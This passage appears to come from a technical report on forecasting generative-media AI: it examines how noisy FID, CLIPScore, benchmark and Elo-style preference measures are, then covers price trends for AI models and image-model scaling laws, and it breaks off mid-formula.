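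In one study, researchers trained 25 copies of one mid-sized model and had each copy produce ten sets of pictures, for 250 FID scores in all. The best was 33.59 and the worst 35.69. They say half a point is enough to reorder a published ranking. The standard deviation of FID was 0.14 across new sets of pictures from the same network and 0.44 across retrained networks, or 3.2 times as much. Researchers who publish an error bar normally calculate it from new pictures made by a single trained network, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty.

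Varying one kind of randomness at a time showed where the spread came from. The noise in training had the largest effect, with a standard deviation of 0.34, followed by the initial parameters (0.29) and the order of the pictures (0.22). With all three fixed, the standard deviation was only 0.05, due to tiny differences in how several processors add up numbers.

Bigger models and longer training did little to narrow the spread between runs, which stayed at around 1–2% of the FID across four model sizes and from 200,000 to 2 million training steps. In the largest model, the luckiest run needed 1 million steps to reach the FID that the unluckiest run reached after 2 million. In the two smallest models, the luckiest run was 1.25 times as fast as the unluckiest.

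Noise of 1.3% is harmless to a forecaster while FID is halving, but it matters once the gains are small. If a new model is truly 5% better than the old one and each score has a random error of 1.3%, the difference between the scores has a random error of 1.3% × √2, or about 1.8%. The measured gain could easily be anywhere from 1.4% to 8.6%.

Generation settings affect the score much more than luck does. When Dufour and colleagues tuned the guidance strength (the factor s that exaggerates the influence of the prompt or label) for each network, the average FID of the 25 copies fell from 34.7 to 7.4 without any retraining. A forecaster who compared an untuned score from one year with a tuned score from the next would see a nearly fivefold improvement even if the models were no better. Tuning also changed the ranking, moving eight of the 25 copies by five places or more.

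All of this evidence comes from one family of models that generate images from category labels. The noise may be larger or smaller for text-to-image models, but single runs of those models are probably no more reliable.

### Whether the picture matches the prompt

FID doesn't measure whether an image matches the user's request, so researchers usually supplement it with CLIPScore. CLIPScore uses CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same with a sentence. OpenAI trained them so that an image's vector is closer in direction to its own caption's vector than to a wrong caption's. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between the image and text vectors, multiplied by a constant.

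Even for a real photograph and an accurate caption, the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings is typically only about 0.3, so it isn't obvious what CLIPScore a perfect image would get. Developers can also raise the score by increasing guidance, which makes images match the prompt more closely but can leave them garish. CLIP also largely ignores which words describe which objects, so for the prompt "a red cube on a blue ball", an image of a blue cube on a red ball scores about as well as a correct one. A forecaster can use CLIPScore to find when models began to draw roughly the right things, but that happened years ago.

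A stricter method is to generate pictures from a fixed list of prompts, such as "three apples beside a blue vase", and check each one. An object detector can count the apples, or a model that reads images can answer yes-or-no questions about them. The result is a percentage, which is easy to understand but cannot rise above 100, and researchers call reaching that limit saturation. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a new test because text-to-image models have become everyday tools for professionals, who now need more than a simple match between text and picture.

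The score may level off before the models are perfect. Suppose the automatic checker gives the wrong verdict on 5% of pictures. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 86%, one that is right 98% of the time would score 93%, and a flawless one would score 95%. The last few points of real progress are easy to miss, and developers who keep tuning their models against the checker may start fitting them to its mistakes.

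Equal gains in a percentage score can also represent very different improvements. Going from 50% to 51% changes almost nothing for a user, while going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures. A forecaster can fix this by plotting the odds of success, p/(1 − p), on a logarithmic axis, where the first step multiplies the odds by about 1.04 and the second by about 2. This doesn't make the scores less noisy, since on a test of 100 prompts a single prompt is the difference between 98% and 99%.

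### Preference ratings and their arithmetic

Preference ratings already use a scale of odds. A voter sees two pictures that two models made from the same prompt, doesn't know which model made which, and picks the better one. A statistician then gives every model a rating R, such that the differences between ratings reproduce the share of votes each model won:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

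If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes | Odds of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 53% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |

The formula comes from chess, where the Elo system adjusts a player's rating after each game. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) explains that this suits AI models poorly. Recent games should count for more in chess because players improve over a career, but a model doesn't change between releases, and the right settings for updating its rating aren't obvious. Many leaderboards now use a method called Bradley–Terry to fit all the votes at once, then report the results on the Elo scale.

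Each additional 100 Elo points multiplies a model's odds of winning a vote by 1.8, anywhere on the scale. But equal gains in those odds may not reflect equal improvements in quality. A 100-point lead might come from drawing the right number of fingers in one year and from slightly better lighting in another.

Ratings have no built-in ceiling, but careless voters create one. If one vote in ten is a random click, a model that should win every comparison will win only 95% of its votes, and its lead over the losing model can't exceed about 510 points. Random votes compress the scale most where the differences between models are largest, which is also where a long trend needs the scale to be accurate.

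The other, more serious problem is that only differences between ratings affect the predictions. Adding 500 to every model's rating would change nothing, so someone has to fix the scale by hand. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, sets FLUX.2 [dev], an image model from November 2025, at 1000, according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. A rating of 1195 means only that a model should beat FLUX.2 [dev] in about 75% of votes with the company's current prompts and voters.

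### Why one model has two ratings

The top score on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* fell from 1339 in about June 2026 to 1195 in early autumn, even though OpenAI had released two models better than the earlier leader, its GPT Image 2 (high). That model's own score fell from 1339 to 1171, which put it third, 24 points behind the stronger new model. A forecaster who tracked the top score would wrongly conclude that AI images had become much worse.

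If the company had only moved the zero point, every model would have dropped by the same amount. Six models appear in both editions, and their ratings fell by very different amounts:

| Model | About June 2026 | Early autumn 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (high) | 1339 | 1171 | −168 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (high) | 1265 | 1105 | −160 |
| HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 | 1265 | 1020 | −245 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1255 | 1124 | −131 |
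| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic) | 1230 | 993 | −237 |
| ERNIE Image | 1167 | 913 | −254 |

The most likely cause is a change in both voters and prompts. Hugging Face's *Launching the Artificial Analysis Text to Image Leaderboard & Arena* reports that the leaderboard began in 2024 with more than 45,000 public votes, and the June edition still describes its rankings as the result of blind votes by users. Artificial Analysis now uses private evaluators whom it screens, and its *Image Model Comparisons* describes the ratings as a mix of votes from a recruited panel and public votes from before 1 January 2026. GPT Image 2 came out in April, so the public votes behind its June rating no longer count.

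The current prompts cover ten uses, from advertising to interface design, and nine abilities, from spelling to physics, all weighted equally. Voters also see short hints about what to look for. The company refreshes the prompts every month and retires those on which the stronger model no longer wins more often than chance. This keeps the test from saturating, but the December test differs from the June one. Removing prompts on which all models do equally well probably also widens the gaps between them.

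More careful voters could explain part of the change. GPT Image 2's lead over ERNIE Image grew from 172 points in June to 258 in the autumn, or from 73% of votes to 82%. If the autumn figure is right, random clicks on about a quarter of the June votes would be enough to produce the smaller lead. But random clicks can only shrink a lead, and GPT Image 2's lead over Google's Nano Banana 2 was larger in June (84 points) than in the autumn (47). The new voters or the new prompts must therefore also favour different pictures. New releases can't explain all of HiDream's fall from a tie for second place to 28th, because 13 of the 27 models above it were out before June.

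Other leaderboards also disagree about how much a new model improves on its predecessor. Microsoft announced in August that its MAI-Image-2.6 had gained 79 points over MAI-Image-2.5 on Arena, a public voting site (Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026)). In the autumn edition of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, the gain is 45 points. The Arena gain implies that the new model wins 61% of votes against the old one, while the Artificial Analysis gain implies 56%. A trend line based on the Arena figure would be nearly twice as steep.

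Arena changes its rules too. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, its image ratings have included votes from sessions in which an AI agent does the work since 26 October 2026, and in May it revised GPT Image 2's score once it had votes from its full user base. On some of its other leaderboards, Arena found that voters in one type of session favoured the answer on the left, and it now corrects for that.

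Developers can also end up with an inflated rating by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing the best one, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Critics of Arena's chatbot ratings put the possible advantage at over 100 points. Arena's *Our response* argues that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread, and puts the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Arena has an interest in the lower figure, but its point about new votes is sound. Even 11 points would be nearly half the gap between GPT Image 2 and its successor.

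A forecaster can avoid this problem by taking every point from a single edition, in which one set of voters has rated old and new models together. The autumn edition gives a usable series for OpenAI's models: DALL·E 2 at 542, DALL·E 3 at 776, GPT Image 1 at 1010, GPT Image 2 at 1171 and the best version of GPT Image 2.5 at 1195. The last two ratings each have a margin of about 9 points either way, so the true gap between them could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 37 points. DALL·E 2's rating depends on very few wins, since it should get only about one vote in 44 against the newest model. Voters also judge it on charts and app screens, which few people asked for when it came out in 2022, and this probably makes it look worse than it did to its first users.

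The company generates one 1024 by 1024 pixel image per prompt, using each model's default settings. The ratings therefore measure a typical first attempt, which is what most users get, and exclude any gain from larger images or from choosing the best of many tries.

### When better-looking is not more real

The picture that voters find nicer isn't necessarily the more believable one. Soft light, smooth skin and a tidy background may win votes, while real snapshots often have flat light and clutter. If voters reward polish, making a model's pictures look more like ordinary photographs could lower its score.

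Gu's proposal for a better scale has this problem. He suggests showing voters a generated picture and a real one that fit the same caption, and recording how often they prefer the generated one. He expects the rate to approach 0.5 as models improve. The big advantage over ratings between models is that a set of real pictures can stay the same for decades. But the rate will settle at 0.5 only if voters want realism. If they prefer polish, a model could reach 0.6 with pictures that nobody would mistake for photographs, and a later, more realistic model would score lower. Asking voters "which of these is a photograph?" would measure realism directly, with a natural end point at 50% correct answers.

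### Success at a named task

A test of dance videos showed the same split between looks and correctness. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) describes how two newsrooms, The Markup and CalMatters, gave nine prompts to each of four commercial video models: OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kuaishou's Kling 2.5 and a model from MiniMax. Each prompt asked for one dancer doing a particular dance, such as the Macarena, the chicken dance, a Mexican folklórico dance or the bird dance of the Cahuilla, a Native American people in California. The newsrooms ran each prompt once per model and judged the 36 videos on six yes-or-no questions, including whether the figure danced at all, whether it did the right dance, and whether its body and movements stayed plausible. Dancers who knew the traditional dances checked the videos of them.

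Of the 36 videos, 35 showed somebody dancing, but none showed the dance in the prompt. Eleven had faults such as clothes that changed suddenly or limbs that melted and re-formed, though this was clearly better than in the newsrooms' first tests in late 2024. A choreographer who confirmed that one modern-dance video had the wrong movement also called it "staggeringly lifelike", so it might have done very well in a preference vote.

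A count of successes is the measure closest to what a user wants to know, but it may not move for years. Zero out of 36 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%, so a model that improved from 0% to 5% could easily produce the same result. A run of zeros also has no slope to extend. The count of visible faults is more useful for a trend because it can fall gradually, but it is also imprecise. With 11 out of 36, the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 47%, and the uncertainty is greater still because the 36 videos come from only nine prompts.

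The Markup lists several limitations that matter for repeating its test. The reporters wrote the prompts to suit the guide for one of the four models, and OpenAI's filter rejected three prompts until the reporters removed names and dates. They didn't try giving the models a starting image, which is how companies advertise dance videos. Step-by-step descriptions of the dances didn't help. To get a trend, someone would have to run the same nine prompts under the same rules on each new generation of models. More prompts would be better, though a three-year bet on image models depended on only five.

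### Video, speech and music

The measures for other media mostly copy those for pictures and have the same faults. Researchers apply the FID formula to video and music by replacing Inception with a network for moving images or sound, so the scores still have a floor and still depend on an ageing network. For votes on video, Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* also relies on private evaluators. Each medium has its own scale, so the two models that share first place with 1211 points in a 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* aren't necessarily better at video than the 1195-point model is at pictures. Within the video leaderboard, their 112-point lead over the third-placed model corresponds to winning about 66% of the votes against it.

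Speech has a measure that pictures lack: the share of words that speech-recognition software gets wrong when it transcribes a generated recording. This error rate costs little to measure and is repeatable, but it can't go below the software's own error rate, and a flat robotic voice can get a perfect score. To measure naturalness, researchers usually ask listeners to rate recordings from 1 to 5. Real recordings typically average somewhat below 5, so a good synthetic voice's score soon has almost no room to rise. Music has no comparable error rate, so its forecasters have to depend on people's preferences even more than picture forecasters do.

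| Measure | What it can forecast | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Statistical closeness to a fixed set of photographs, for models tested in the same way | Floor above zero; depends on sample size, guidance and luck; takes no account of the prompt |
| CLIPScore | Early progress in drawing roughly the right things | Mixes up which colour or position belongs to which object; rises with stronger guidance |
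| Score on a fixed list of prompts | Success on that kind of prompt, best plotted as odds | Saturates near the top, sometimes early because of the checker's errors |
| Preference ratings from one edition | Share of votes a newer model will win against an older one | Judges old models on new prompts; rewards polish as well as accuracy |
| Preference ratings from several editions | Nothing, unless someone rates the old models again | Changes of voters, prompts or zero point look like progress or decline |
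| Preference against real photographs | How near models are to matching real pictures in appeal | Can pass 50% without realism |
| Success at a named task | When a user can rely on a model for that task | Stays at zero for a long time, then may rise quickly; small tests are very noisy |
| Word errors in speech | Intelligibility | Stops at the software's own error rate; ignores how natural the voice sounds |

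## Whether the price of a given quality follows an experience curve

Among forecasts about generated media, the cost of a fixed quality is the most like the solar-panel case. An analyst picks a standard, such as the picture quality of GPT Image 1, and records the price of matching it each month. If that price falls by a regular percentage each year, or each time the total number of pictures ever generated doubles, the usual models and their error bands apply. The hard part is keeping quality constant, because the models on sale change every few months.

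### Three ways to build a price series

Economists have three common ways of doing it. A matched-model index follows the posted price of one unchanged product from month to month. A threshold series records the price of the cheapest product at or above a set quality. A hedonic index uses regression to separate price from features:

log price = month effect + β × quality + effects of other features + noise

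Here β measures how much more sellers charge for better quality, and the change in the month effect is the change in price at constant quality.

The measured change in price depends heavily on the method, as an invented example shows. Image model A has a rating of 1000 and costs $100 per 1,000 pictures, and model B has a rating of 1100 and costs $200. A year later both are still on sale at the same prices, alongside two new models, C (rated 1100, $100) and D (rated 1200, $200). A matched-model index shows no change, because the prices of A and B are the same in both years. The price of the best model on the market also stays at $200. The price of the cheapest model rated 1100 or more falls by 50%, from $200 to $100. A hedonic regression on all six prices gives a fall of 19%, because the outdated A and B still count among the second year's prices. If all buyers have moved to C and D and the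 regression weights models by sales, it gives a fall of 50%.

### What language-model prices have done

The good evidence on AI prices concerns language models, which write text and code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Its hedonic price index, which holds capability, speed and a few other features fixed, falls 71% a year. Its matched-model index, which tracks the prices of the same models over time, falls only 14% a year. When weighted by use, the matched-model index rises about 11%, because sellers raised the promotional launch prices of two popular models once those models had customers. Sellers changed a model's price in only 3.5% of the weeks in the data.

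So language models get cheaper mainly because new ones arrive. Older models tend to lose customers while their prices stay the same. On the OpenRouter marketplace, a leading model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. Customers there can switch models by changing one line of text, so they probably leave sooner than most buyers do.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found the same split in a separate set of 21,024 posted prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell about 7% a year and the hedonic index about 40%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. The record is too short to tell whether this is a pause or the end of the trend.

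Zhu's tests of the quality scale matter even more for a hedonic index of AI-generated images. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the scale showed signs that their questions had leaked into models' training data. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But under two of the three ways of handling measurement error, it lowered the estimated yearly fall by 0.40 to 0.51 in logarithms, which is most or all of the headline estimate of 0.51. A hedonic index depends on the distances between models, and these can differ greatly between two scales that rank the models identically.

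Threshold series show much faster declines. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole tests instead of tokens. They multiplied the tokens a model used on a test by the lowest price anyone charged for them, so the total includes the extra tokens that newer models use for reasoning. The price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, though the intervals are wide. It fell 5.3-fold on a science test (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 4.7-fold on a software test (0.7 to 32), so prices on the software test may not have fallen at all.

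Over the same period, the cost of running the *best* model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction with an example. If the price of computation falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computation, the best score costs 10 times as much as before.

The largest estimate comes from the research group Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In their most striking example, the price of reaching one score on a science test fell 725-fold in under 18 months. That is about 80-fold a year, or six times their average, but the comparison starts when that score was still expensive.

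The starting point matters because the price of a given score falls more slowly the longer ago the score was first reached. The price falls 66% per quarter at first, and 32% per quarter two years later. A forecaster who extended the initial rate for two years would predict a price about 5,600 times lower. If the rate instead eased evenly between the two figures, the price would fall about 350-fold. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

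The OECD's estimates show slower price declines. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, reported that its quality-adjusted index had fallen 80% in two years. A 2026 update, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, shows the index for language models falling by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year.

| Series for language models | What it holds fixed | Change in price per year |
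|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, matched models, weighted by use | The model | +11% |
| Zhu, matched models | The model | −7% |
| Zhang and colleagues, matched models, unweighted | The model | −14% |
| Zhu, hedonic | Capability | −40% |
| OECD index | Quality | about −50% |
| Zhang and colleagues, hedonic | Capability and other features | −71% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cheapest model | Test score | −80% to −90% |
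| Roodman and Bye, cheapest method | Test score | −92% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, best model | Nothing | 3 to 18 times higher |

The series cover different periods and use different units, but most of the spread probably comes from what each one holds fixed. Forecasters who want to know what today's quality will cost should use the threshold series, because buyers who can switch will take the cheapest adequate model.

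These series track prices, which may differ from production costs. A reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss, so subsidy may explain part of the fall in prices. The price per token or test question may also differ from the price per completed task. Zhu tried to measure the latter and could not establish a decline, but token counts were available for only a few of the cheapest models.

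### Prices of images

Zhu's data leave out images, audio and video. The OECD collects prices for some of these. According to its *AIKoD data* note, it averages the price of 100 images over all sellers and compares this with the model's Artificial Analysis rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The note gives no index values. If the rescaling sets the best model at 1, each new best model lowers the scores of all older models.

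Developers' price lists are enough to build a rough series. The table gives launch prices for an image of about 1024 by 1024 pixels, at the "high" setting for the GPT Image models and the standard setting for DALL·E 3. All ratings come from the autumn 2026 edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

| Launch | Model | Price per 1,000 images | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | DALL·E 2 | $20 | 542 |
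| November 2023 | DALL·E 3 | $40 | 776 |
| April 2025 | GPT Image 1 | $167 | 1010 |
| November 2025 | FLUX.2 [dev] | about $12 | 1000 |
| December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | $133 | 1105 |
| February 2026 | Nano Banana 2 | $67 | 1124 |
| April 2026 | GPT Image 2 | about $210 | 1171 |

The price of the best model has roughly doubled every year, from $20 per 1,000 images in late 2022 to about $210 for the top image models of 2026. As with language models, the price per token fell while the price of the output rose. OpenAI charged $40 per million image output tokens for GPT Image 1 and $30 for GPT Image 2, but an image grew from about 4,200 tokens to about 7,000, so its price rose by a quarter.

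The price of a fixed quality, by contrast, fell. In April 2025 a rating of 1000 cost $167 per 1,000 images. Seven months later FLUX.2 [dev], an open model from the German company Black Forest Labs that several hosting firms sell, reached it for about $12. This 14-fold fall was as fast as the initial rate that Roodman and Bye found for language models. Other models may have reached the same rating for less, so $12 is an upper limit on the lowest price.

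Raising the quality threshold to 1010, GPT Image 1's own rating, shrinks the price fall from 14-fold to 2.5-fold. FLUX.2 [dev] is rated 10 points lower and no longer qualifies, so the cheapest model in the table that still does is Nano Banana 2, at $67. But a 10-point difference means FLUX.2 [dev] should win about 49% of votes against GPT Image 1 instead of 50%. No viewer would notice that difference, and it is about the size of the ratings' margin of error.

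A hedonic regression uses all the models at once. Fitted to the seven rows of the table, it estimates that price falls about 23-fold a year at a constant rating, with a 95% interval from 2-fold to 240-fold. It also implies that 100 extra rating points multiply the price by eight, which is hard to believe. The regression can barely separate the effect of better quality from that of time, because ratings and dates rose almost together (correlation 0.98). Without FLUX.2 [dev], the estimate drops to about 4-fold, and the interval includes rising prices.

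### Where a changed rating scale breaks the series

All of this requires ratings from a single edition. In June 2026, five or more models were rated at least 1200. By the autumn none were, because the company had changed its voters and prompts. A forecaster who had set the standard at 1200 in June would then have had no price to record for that quality.

Defining the standard by a named model is safer, though it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the standard is "at least as good as GPT Image 1.5", which cost $133 in December 2025. In the autumn edition, Nano Banana 2 beats that model by 19 points, so the price of meeting the standard halved to $67 within three months. In the June edition, Nano Banana 2 trails it by 10 points, so its price is excluded from the series, even though the prices and pictures are the same in both cases.

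A standard that doesn't depend on a leaderboard would avoid this. In a December 2026 entry, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults correctly identified AI-generated images about 71% of the time when early Midjourney models had made them, but only 54% of the time for models released since 2025. A forecaster could track the price of the cheapest model whose images people correctly identify no more than, for example, 60% of the time. But people may get better at spotting fakes with practice, which would make an unchanged model look worse. Recent models are also already near the 50% expected from guessing, so the test can show when convincing photographs became available at a given price but can measure little improvement after that.

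A price per picture also leaves out failed attempts. If a model costs $12 per 1,000 pictures and gets a difficult request right one time in twenty, 1,000 usable pictures cost $240. With a model that costs $210 per 1,000 and succeeds nine times in ten, they cost $233. The first model is far cheaper for easy requests, so the price of a given quality depends on what people ask for.

### Prices of video

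Video prices have a much shorter record. Google sold its Veo 3 model to developers for $0.75 per second of video with sound in July 2025 and cut the price to $0.40 in September. Its successor, Veo 3.1, arrived in October at the same price. OpenAI launched Sora 2 that month at $0.10 per second, with a higher-quality version at $0.30 to $0.50 depending on the resolution.

Google cut the price of Veo 3 by 47% in two months without changing the product, which language-model sellers rarely do. The cut may reflect cheaper computing or a high launch price that competition brought down, and the price alone isn't enough to tell which. The product sold by the second has also changed. Google's previous model, Veo 2, cost $0.35 a second without sound, so the move to Veo 3 either doubled the price of a second of video or added a second product, sound. These prices won't form a quality-adjusted series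 until the same voters rate clips with and without sound from several model generations, at the same length and resolution.

### How many pictures people have made

Testing Wright's law also requires a figure for cumulative production. No one publishes a full count, but OpenAI has announced its output often enough for an estimate. In November 2022 people were making more than 4 million pictures a day with DALL·E 2, or about 28 million a week. In spring 2025 ChatGPT's new image generator produced about 700 million in its first week or so. In November 2026 the figure was 4 billion a week.

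Output grew 143-fold in four years from the first figure to the last, or about 3.5-fold a year. Steady growth at that rate would put output at roughly 560 million pictures a week in April 2025, not far from the reported 700 million. It would also put the cumulative total at about 170 billion pictures, which is the current yearly output of 208 billion divided by 1.24, the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The cumulative total would then have doubled about seven times since late 2022.

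The growth is less steady than it looks, because companies announce such numbers when they have something to celebrate. OpenAI's last two figures, "more than 3 billion" in September and 4 billion in November, suggest growth of up to 6.5-fold a year.

The total also covers only one company. Everypixel, a stock-image business, estimated in August 2023 that people had made about 15 billion AI pictures, some 80% of them with software based on the open model Stable Diffusion. Anyone can run such a model on a home computer, and nobody counts the results. Data on video are even scarcer. Google reported 40 million Veo 3 clips in the first seven weeks, or 320 million seconds at eight seconds each, but growth can't be estimated from one early total.

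### Whether making pictures makes them cheaper

Even a perfect count of output would be a doubtful choice for the horizontal axis of an experience curve. Workers in an aircraft factory get faster with each plane, but an image model doesn't learn from the pictures it generates for customers, and the billionth picture takes the same arithmetic as the first. GPT Image 1 kept its list price through 2025 while people made huge numbers of pictures with it.

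The largest price drop in the table is also hard to attribute to production. OpenAI's users made most of the pictures counted above, but Black Forest Labs, which had served far fewer, brought the price of a 1000-rated picture down to $12. Experience could explain this only if OpenAI's experience had reached a competitor within months. Published research and hired engineers can spread knowledge that fast, but the number of pictures OpenAI's customers request can't do so by itself.

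There is some direct evidence on why language models got cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone may run these, so competing sellers can't charge much above the cost of the hardware. On the science test, their price fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper chips explain a factor of about 1.4, which leaves about 3.2 for better methods, such as designs that use only part of the network for each word. Closed models got cheaper a little faster, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition reducing profit margins. Roodman and Bye's comparison also suggests that cheaper chips explain only part of the decline, since the price of AI fell six times as fast as the price of computing. Nobody has published a similar breakdown for images, but chips and research are the likely causes there too.

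A reasonable counterargument is that production does lower prices, but with a delay and through the research budget. Every paying customer adds to the money for research, and users' choices between pictures can become training data. A company that serves 4 billion pictures a week also has a strong reason to make each one cheaper to compute. If this is right, the research budget would be the better axis, but companies don't publish that either. Zhang and colleagues note that no developer even discloses how its development spending divides between a particular version and the know-how it carries into later ones.

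A test like the one on wartime American weapons would need a surge in demand that neither price nor quality caused. The surge in ChatGPT use in spring 2025 doesn't qualify, because people came for its suddenly improved images.

### The learning rate and its band

A learning rate is still easy to calculate from these figures. As in the solar example, the Wright exponent is the rate of price decline divided by the rate of output growth. The regression's central estimate of the price decline is 3.1 in logarithms, and 3.1 / 1.24 = 2.5, which implies that each doubling of output lowers the price by 82%. That is almost the same as the absurd figure for American milk, and for a similar reason. The regression's uncertainty alone gives a range of 34% to 95%. Leaving out FLUX.2 [dev] lowers the central figure to 56% and makes the interval too wide to be informative.

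A forecaster can ignore production and extrapolate the price over time, but the error band is hardly narrower. The table covers about three yearly changes. For a forecast three years ahead, the error formula gives a variance of K² × (3 + 9/3), where K is the size of a typical yearly shock and must be borrowed from another technology. Using the K for hard disks, 0.32, the price could be nearly 5 times higher or lower than the central forecast. Using the K for DNA sequencing, 0.83, it could be 58 times higher or lower. DNA sequencing is the better guide, because technologies that improve faster tend to be more erratic, and AI prices have fallen even faster than sequencing prices.

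The central forecast soon falls below a rough estimate of computing costs. A fall of 23-fold a year, starting from $12 per 1,000 pictures, would reach a tenth of a cent in three years. The 2022 research model described earlier needed some 59 trillion operations for one small picture. On a chip that rents for $2 an hour and does 300 trillion useful operations a second, the arithmetic for 1,000 of those pictures would cost about 11 cents, roughly a hundred times the forecast price. Developers can cut the number of steps and chips will get cheaper, so the cost could fall below 11 cents. But prices can't fall 23-fold a year for long unless the computation behind each picture shrinks at a similar pace, and no one has shown that it does.

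## Forecasting quality from computing power

Training compute is a better predictor of an image model's quality than cumulative production, because the model learns from its training and not from the pictures it makes for customers. The effect of compute is also easier to separate from the effect of time than the effect of production was for solar panels. Researchers can train a small model and a large one in the same month on the same pictures, so if the large one is better, the passage of time can't be the reason.

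A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to such experiments. A common form is

M(C) = A × C^(−α) + F

M is a quality measure where lower is better, such as FID (the statistical distance between generated and real pictures), and C is training compute. A sets the scale, α sets how quickly M falls as compute grows, and F is a floor that more compute does not lower. This is Wright's law with compute in place of production, plus a floor like the one under the cost of wind power.

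Suppose a hypothetical model has a score of 15, a floor of 5 and α = 0.25, so it is 10 points above the floor. Ten times the compute multiplies those 10 points by 10^(−0.25), or 0.56, so the new score is 5 + 5.6 = 10.6. A hundred times the compute gives 8.2, and ten thousand times gives 6.0. Under the same law, the first tenfold increase improves the score by 4.4 points and the fourth by only 0.8.

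As with wind power, the floor is hard to see early on. A law with no floor, fitted to the scores of 15 and 10.6, predicts 7.5 at a hundred times the compute, close to the true 8.2. At ten thousand times the compute it predicts 3.8, which is below the floor.

Most scaling studies measure the model's *loss*, the average squared error of its predictions in training, because it is easy to record and doesn't depend on how the developer later generates pictures. Loss cannot reach zero, because many different originals could have produced the same noisy picture and even a perfect network can only predict their average. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) estimates this unavoidable error separately and then fits a law to the rest. The result is 0.3675 × C^(−0.014) + 0.015, where C is compute, so ten times the compute removes only about 3% of the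 avoidable loss.

### From plots to formulas

Researchers have plotted quality against compute for about as long as modern diffusion models have existed. In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), Li, Zou and colleagues trace the idea to work that includes OpenAI's *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), which examined how FID changes with training compute. In 2022, Peebles and Xie found a strong correlation between FID and the number of operations their network needs per image. Their largest network reached an FID of 2.27 on labelled photographs. Larger networks also learned faster, and their loss levelled off at a lower value, according to the supplement, *Scalable Diffusion Models* (2023).

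A correlation alone doesn't show how good a model ten times larger would be. Li and colleagues fitted formulas to estimate this, using networks of 0.4 to 4 billion parameters and up to about 600 million images. They measured the share of questions about a picture that another model answers as the prompt implies. This score grew as 0.47 × C^0.02, where C is compute, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 0.84 to about 0.88. Starting from 0.84, the formula passes the maximum possible score of 1 after roughly 6,000 times the compute, and the researchers offer it only as an approximation within a range. They had already seen signs of a limit, because making the network both wider and deeper was hardly better than doing either alone.

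Liang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers*, then ran something close to a hindcast. They trained text-to-image models at six compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, picked the best model size at each, and fitted two laws with no floor:

loss = 2.39 × C^(−0.0273)

FID = 2,256,600 × C^(−0.234)

They used the laws to predict the results of a run with 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, 250 times their largest previous budget, and then trained that model. Its loss and FID were both close to the predictions. One run isn't much of a test, but few forecasts of technological progress extrapolate by so large a factor.

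The two laws describe the same models but give very different impressions of progress. Over that 250-fold increase, the loss falls by 14%, from 0.74 to 0.63, while FID falls by 73%, from about 91 to 25. Much of the loss has little to do with what viewers can see. These FID values were calculated with CLIP's image network instead of the older Inception network, so they aren't comparable with the FIDs in most other papers.

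### The Abra study

The most thorough image study so far comes from Luma AI, a company that makes image and video models. In *ABRA*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained six models of the same design, with 60 million, 120 million, 250 million, 500 million, 1 billion and 2 billion parameters. The runs span about 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. They trained each model on web images of about 512 by 512 pixels with rewritten captions.

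The researchers wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. The network reads a picture as tokens, small patches of the compressed image, of which a 512 by 512 picture has 1,024. Learning from one token takes about six operations per parameter, so

C = 6 × N × D

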